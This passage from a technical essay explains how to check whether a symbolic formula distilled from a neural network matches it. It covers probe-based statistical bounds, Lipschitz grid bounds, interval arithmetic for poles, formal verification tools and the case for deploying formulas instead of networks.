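The formula also has poles at ordinary input values, which are easy to miss because the agreement is high. If the inputs are in their original units, the first term has poles at body mass indices of about 25.9, 27.5, 32.2 and 33.8. The spikes are narrow because c is small, so they change the predicted class of few test points. But an auditor who used the formula to study the effect of body mass index would find sudden jumps that the network cannot have.

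In the credit data, a formula may omit a variable the network uses. Each applicant's record is converted to 61 numerical variables, including whether the applicant is a foreign worker. If the chosen applicant and the 40 neighbours that SLIME used in this test are all foreign workers, that variable never changes in the fitted sample and will almost certainly be missing from the formula, however strongly it affects the network's output. To find out whether foreign-worker status affects the decision, the auditor has to change it in the applicant's record and run the network.

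## How to check a formula against the network and bound the gap

If a formula suggests a flaw in the network, an auditor can confirm it with one or two runs of the network. Showing that the network has no such flaw is much harder, because the auditor has to rule it out at every input in the region, including untested ones. The formula helps with this only if there is a bound on how far its output can differ from the network's anywhere in the region.

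*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability, describes a similar difficulty called the proxy fidelity problem. Researchers in this field study the computations inside networks, but they often analyse a more readable proxy instead of the model itself. If they find no mechanism for deception in the proxy, the original model may still contain one, because two networks can produce the same outputs by different computations. They can also make the opposite error, because a proxy can have features that the original lacks.

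A formula for a whole network avoids the hardest part of this problem, because claims about outputs require only that the outputs match, and an auditor can measure that directly. Barez and colleagues suggest that future theory might bound how far a proxy's internal computation can differ from the original's. Such bounds already exist for outputs. They also advise researchers to state what share of a model they examined and to word their conclusions accordingly. For a formula, this means reporting the region checked, the source and number of the probes, and the largest gap that the check allows.

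### Random probes

Call an input a violation if the gap between formula and network there exceeds a chosen tolerance ε. Let p be the share of violations in the distribution that supplies the probes. The chance that n independent probes include no violation is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−pn). This chance is 5% when

p ≈ ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n.

If 3,000 probes contain no violation, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that violations make up less than about 0.1% of the distribution. A single violation raises the bound to about 0.16%. The bound does not depend on the number of variables.

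The probes have to be new, because if the search used them, or the auditor chose the formula by its results on them, finding no violations may only reflect that choice. An auditor who tests ten formulas on the same probes and keeps one with no violations should replace 3/n with about 5.3/n.

The bound also applies only to the distribution that the probes came from. Suppose an auditor draws 3,000 probes evenly from a box and finds no violations, but real applicants are spread over only 1% of the box. All the violations could lie in that 1%, so the result shows only that the violation rate among real applicants is below about 10%. Even a rate of 0.1% allows a thousand violations in a million decisions, and the check doesn't limit their size.

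### A grid and the steepness of both functions

To bound the worst case, the auditor needs to know how much the two functions can change between probes. The Lipschitz constant of a function is the most that its output can change per unit of distance. Write L_f and L_g for the constants of the network and the formula, and r for the covering radius, the greatest distance from any input in the region to its nearest probe. Then

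worst-case gap ≤ largest gap at the probes + (L_f + L_g)r.

This holds because moving from any input to its nearest probe changes f by at most L_f r and g by at most L_g r.

One example is the network trained on x² between −3 and 3, with x² as the formula. The formula's steepest slope on this range is 6, and we assume the network's is too. The auditor places 600 probes at the centres of intervals 0.01 wide, so r is 0.005 and the second term is (6 + 6) × 0.005 = 0.06. If the largest gap at the probes is 0.05, the gap is at most 0.11 anywhere between −3 and 3.

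With ten variables, the same spacing takes 600¹⁰, or about 6 × 10²⁷ probes. At a billion queries a second, this would take about 190 billion years. Ten probes per variable would still mean ten billion queries, and the second term would rise to 3.6, which is too large for most claims. (Distance here means the largest change in any one variable, and the example keeps the constants the same.)

The bound is often looser than it needs to be, because it allows for f and g changing in opposite directions. A tighter bound uses how quickly the gap between them can change. If the ReLU network joins points on the parabola with straight pieces 0.2 wide, its slope never differs from the parabola's by more than 0.2. Ten probes then give the same 0.06 that took 600 before.

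For a ReLU network, the product of the layers' spectral norms is always a valid Lipschitz constant, but it can be far too high. For example, three layers that can each stretch an input by a factor of 5 give a constant of 125. The steepest slope measured at the probes can be too low, since the network may be steeper between them.

When a network has only one input, an auditor can avoid the constants by testing every number the computer can represent. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) does this for small networks trained to approximate polynomials, scanning all of the roughly 2.1 billion 32-bit values between −2 and 3 for the largest error. Two such inputs would have more than 10¹⁸ combinations.

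### Interval arithmetic for poles

A pole makes L_g infinite, so the auditor should look for poles before using the grid bound, which requires only the formula. Interval arithmetic evaluates an expression on ranges of inputs and returns a range that is certain to contain every possible value. If the range for a denominator excludes zero, that division creates no pole anywhere in the box.

For example, one of Cox and colleagues' formulas is X = 9.379/(F₁ − 2.247)⁴. For F₁ between 0 and 1, F₁ − 2.247 lies between −2.247 and −1.247, and its fourth power lies between 2.42 and 25.5. The formula therefore has no pole in that range, and X stays between 0.37 and 3.88. For F₁ between 0 and 3, the denominator's range includes zero, and the formula actually has a pole at F₁ = 2.247.

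Other warnings are false, because interval arithmetic treats each appearance of a variable as independent. For x between 0 and 1, the denominator x² − x + 1 is never below 0.75, but interval arithmetic gives a range from 0 to 2. Cutting the interval in half removes the false warning, because the two ranges become 0.5 to 1.25 and 0.25 to 1.5, and neither contains zero. Applied to the formula's derivatives, the same method gives a safe value for L_g.

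### Proving a bound over a box

Formal verification can bound the worst-case gap between a network and a formula without comparing them on a grid of points. Mathiesen, Vertovec and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics*, trained ReLU networks to imitate known formulas for physical systems, then proved that the network and formula differ by at most ε everywhere in a box of inputs. An auditor derives the formula from the network instead, but has to prove the same inequality.

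Their method cuts the box into smaller boxes and replaces the formula in each with a band around its tangent. For x² with x between 0.9 and 1.1, the tangent at the centre is 2x − 1, and x² is never below it or more than 0.01 above it. The solver Marabou then searches for an input where the network's output is at least ε above the bottom of the band or at least ε below the top. If there is none, the bound holds in that box. If Marabou finds one, the method compares the network with the actual formula there. A gap above ε is a counterexample. Otherwise the band was too wide, and the method halves the box and tries again.

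The table shows times for four of the ten formulas that Mathiesen and colleagues tested with networks of three 64-unit layers. For comparison, they ran dReal, a solver that handles the nonlinear formula directly.

| Formula | Inputs | Tangent method | dReal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water tank | 1 | 0.6 seconds | 459 seconds |
| Jet engine | 2 | 19 seconds | Over 1 hour |
| Steam governor | 3 | 69 seconds | Over 1 hour |
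| Low-thrust spacecraft | 7 | 95 seconds | Over 1 hour |

The tangent method certified all ten networks, while dReal ran out of time on eight. But these cases were favourable, because the networks were trained on the formulas themselves, with a penalty on the largest gap, which made a tight bound possible. A short formula distilled from an existing network will usually fit less closely, and no method can prove an ε smaller than the true worst-case gap.

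Another of their tests shows that a network with a low average error can still have violations. The network predicted the next 50 states of a two-variable system with a mean squared error of 0.002 on validation data, or a typical error of about 0.045. With ε set at 0.1, the method certified 99.03% of the box in under three minutes and found violations at two inputs near a corner. Mathiesen and colleagues note that training data often underrepresent corners. An auditor could limit a claim to the certified part of the box, or check whether inputs near that corner ever occur.

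Checking takes much longer for larger networks. Mathiesen and colleagues also compared a network of 4.2 million parameters with a compressed copy of 66,947 parameters, both with three inputs. With ε at 0.6, the check took 89 hours and went through 3.5 million boxes. An audit might be faster because a short formula is much simpler than the compressed copy, but this test doesn't show by how much.

*Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that could treat f − g as a single calculation. It passes upper and lower linear bounds through the calculation one operation at a time. If the final bounds are too loose, it splits the range of an intermediate value in two and bounds each case separately. It accepts sines, products, divisions and exponentials, which cover most operators in distilled formulas.

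The closest test to a formula audit concerned electrical grids. A network calculated how much power each plant should produce, and formulas with sines, products and squares checked whether the plan obeyed the grid's constraints. The method verified 22 of 23 cases, and a direct search found a counterexample in the remaining case. Without splitting, the method verified only 16.

In their image tests, the method verified fewer cases as the networks got wider. For networks of four layers with sine activations, it verified 60 of 100 difficult cases with 100 units per layer, 35 with 200 and 22 with 500. Each case had a five-minute limit and allowed every pixel to change by at most 1/255. A formula's fitted range is usually far larger than that, so a network small enough for these tools to verify in an image test may be too large for them to check over a fitted range.

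The benchmark networks in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), but a network's inclusion does not mean that any tool solved the problem. In *Closing the Loop* (September 2026), Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett still called scalability "the central obstacle" for systems that combine networks with nonlinear dynamics. They explain that solvers that split a problem into cases do not scale to large networks, while those that only propagate bounds lose too much precision.

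Two other methods use the network's structure to bound a gap. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024) compares two networks by bounding their difference directly, and succeeds on larger input regions where other tools almost always run out of time. The method does not directly apply to a formula, which has no layers to pair with the network's. *Optimized Piecewise Affine Abstractions of Neural Networks with Learnable Activation Functions* (2026) builds a surrogate with a worst-case bound, though the result suits a solver better than a human reader. It replaces each curved activation function with straight pieces that have a known maximum error, and distributes a fixed number of pieces among the units to keep the overall gap small.

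A reported proof can also be wrong. Shi and colleagues point out that an earlier study using Marabou reported 96 of 100 images as verified for one network, but a direct attack finds counterexamples for eight of the 100, so at least four of the proofs were invalid. Rounding is another source of error, because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic while the network runs on rounded numbers. Ladner and colleagues report that the 2026 competition reran every counterexample on a fixed version of the software and put those that failed by less than 0.0001 in a separate category. An auditor should rerun any counterexample on the deployed network and leave a margin for rounding in any claim that rests on a proof.

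### Constraints on the search

The auditor can also prevent some gaps by restricting which formulas the search may return. Kronberger and de Franca (2021), in *Shape-constrained Symbolic Regression*, limited a formula's values and slopes, for example by requiring the output to rise with a certain variable, and used interval arithmetic to check candidates during the search. On 19 synthetic and four real problems, their two constrained algorithms found formulas that met the limits, while ordinary symbolic regression did not. Constrained polynomials predicted the test data best but were much longer.

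They took the constraints from prior knowledge of the problem. For an audit, the constraints should come from the network's measured behaviour, because a rule about how the world works could exclude the formula that best reproduces the network's faults. Growth far from the data is a good property to constrain. For the GELU network trained on x², a few distant probes are enough to estimate the slopes of both tails. A search that rejects formulas whose tail slopes differ from these estimates would never return x². But this constrains only the tails, so the formula can still be wrong between them.

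Leaving out operators is a cruder form of constraint. *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression* excludes logarithms and square roots because its optimiser might reach inputs where they are undefined. The search still allows division, so the formulas can still have poles.

### Reducing the gap or narrowing the claim

The simplest remedy for poor extrapolation is to include probes from beyond the training range in the fitted sample. The same falsification paper calls wider sampling particularly important, since its optimiser will use the formula in places that the recordings did not cover. The extra queries take little compute if the auditor has the network, but the formula has to describe more behaviour and will be longer or fit less well near the centre. Xu and colleagues' nearly perfect straight-line fits suggest that a few probes usually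 capture a ReLU network's tail along any single line. Covering all the directions is harder, because ten variables that can each be high or low already give 1,024 corners.

An auditor can use disagreement among formulas to choose where to probe, by evaluating every formula on the Pareto front, or the formulas from several runs, and querying the network where they differ most. This takes very little compute, because the network runs only on the selected inputs. The evidence that this works is indirect. The four formulas for the TetrisCNN classifier give nearly the same values where most of them probably match the network well, but very different values at z = 1, where at least three must be wrong.

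Agreement among the formulas is much weaker evidence. In the example of two drugs tested only separately, every formula on the front would omit the interaction, so all of them would be wrong. Since formulas with similar scores can lead to quite different conclusions, a surrogate chosen by the audited party needs an independent check.

After finding a large gap, the auditor would naturally add inputs from that area to the sample and run the search again, as the falsification method does. Each round requires another search, which typically takes minutes to hours, and if the formula is too simple, refitting will only move the error elsewhere.

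In the toy example, the formula 2.1x differs from the network's output by 4.8 at x = 7, where the network has a fault. If the auditor adds nine more copies of x = 7 to the sample, the best fit becomes about 2.47x. The gap at 7 falls to 2.2, but the gap at 10 rises to 4.7. Refitting helps only if the search can return a formula that can represent the fault, and the auditor then needs new probes to apply the 3/n bound.

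Several local formulas can follow a network more closely than a single global one. The best straight line for x² between −3 and 3 is off by up to 4.5, while six lines, each covering an interval of length 1, are off by at most 0.125. However, using several formulas makes the description longer and adds false jumps at the boundaries between regions, and the number of regions grows quickly with the number of variables. A small region also does not guarantee a good fit. SLIME's formulas for house prices fit worse than a constant at three of five inputs.

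If the audit concerns only which class a network chooses, fitting the decision boundary may be enough. The resulting formula omits how confident the network is. The TetrisCNN boundary formula achieved perfect agreement, but on a task with a single threshold.

The most reliable remedy is to state a range and give no answer outside it. Checking each variable against its minimum and maximum is easy, but it accepts unseen combinations such as a pregnant man. A stricter check accepts only inputs inside boxes where a verifier has proved the gap to be small. Mathiesen and colleagues suggest restricting a system to certified regions in this way. The audit then makes no claim about the remaining inputs, which may include the unusual ones that prompted it.

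### If the network is available, why use a formula?

An auditor who can query the network could skip the formula and test the network directly. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) acknowledge the same point in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, where they judge an explanation of a language model by whether it helps predict how the model will respond to an edited prompt. In one case, a model misdescribed the output range of a short piece of code in 26 of 30 responses, but in only one of 30 after two parameters were renamed from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". Karvonen and colleagues note that such predictions are not useful in themselves, since anyone with access to the model could run the edited prompt, but use them to test whether an explanation contains real information.

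Three tools that read a model's internal activations failed this test. An AI agent with access to them predicted the effects of edits no better than one that saw only the original conversation. Auditors should run a similar comparison on formulas. If an auditor has queried the network 5,000 times, the formula should predict new outputs better than copying the output of the nearest queried input does. Otherwise, it adds little beyond a shorter description.

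A formula can show an auditor where to look. With the cardiovascular formula, one line of algebra gives the whole region where risk appears to fall as blood pressure rises. With queries alone, the auditor would need to suspect the reversal first or sweep blood pressure at many ages. This guidance matters more when each test is expensive, as in the magnet experiments, where formulas helped find real violations after a handful of runs.

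The objection is stronger for claims that a flaw is absent. A verifier that can bound f − g over a box can often bound f over the same box, usually with less work. To show that the output never exceeds a limit T, an auditor should therefore verify the network itself, which also avoids leaving a margin of ε. In principle, claims about direction no longer need a surrogate either. "Risk never falls as blood pressure rises" compares two outputs of one network, and Ladner and colleagues report that the competition's new specification language can express such comparisons, unlike the old one. Proving a bound on the gap between formula and network is worth the effort mainly when the auditor has many questions or does not yet know what to ask, because a single bound supports every later claim about the output's size.

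### If the formula is good enough, why not deploy it?

Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for replacing opaque models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). She argued that an explanation cannot match the original model everywhere, because it would then be the same model and nobody would need the original. She also disputed the common belief that readable models must be less accurate, especially for tabular data with meaningful variables. If a short formula predicts who will repay a loan as well as a network does, a lender has little reason to keep the network.

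The argument is persuasive where such a formula exists, but the evidence for it has to be accuracy against actual outcomes rather than fidelity to the network. Eshbaugh's surrogates, for example, were faithful but inaccurate. Tan and colleagues' Lorenz formulas, by contrast, were poor tools for auditing the network but better candidates for deployment than the network.

Replacing a network with a formula doesn't remove the need to audit the network. A lender that switches to a formula today may still have to explain why the network refused loans last year. For many systems, no adequate formula is available. For example, when Tan and colleagues replaced ten feed-forward blocks of a small language model with formulas, its perplexity nearly tripled.

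A deployed formula needs most of the same checks as one used for auditing. A pole in an audit formula leads the auditor to look for a flaw that the network does not have. If a lender deployed the formula as a credit model, an applicant whose income fell near the pole would receive an absurd score.
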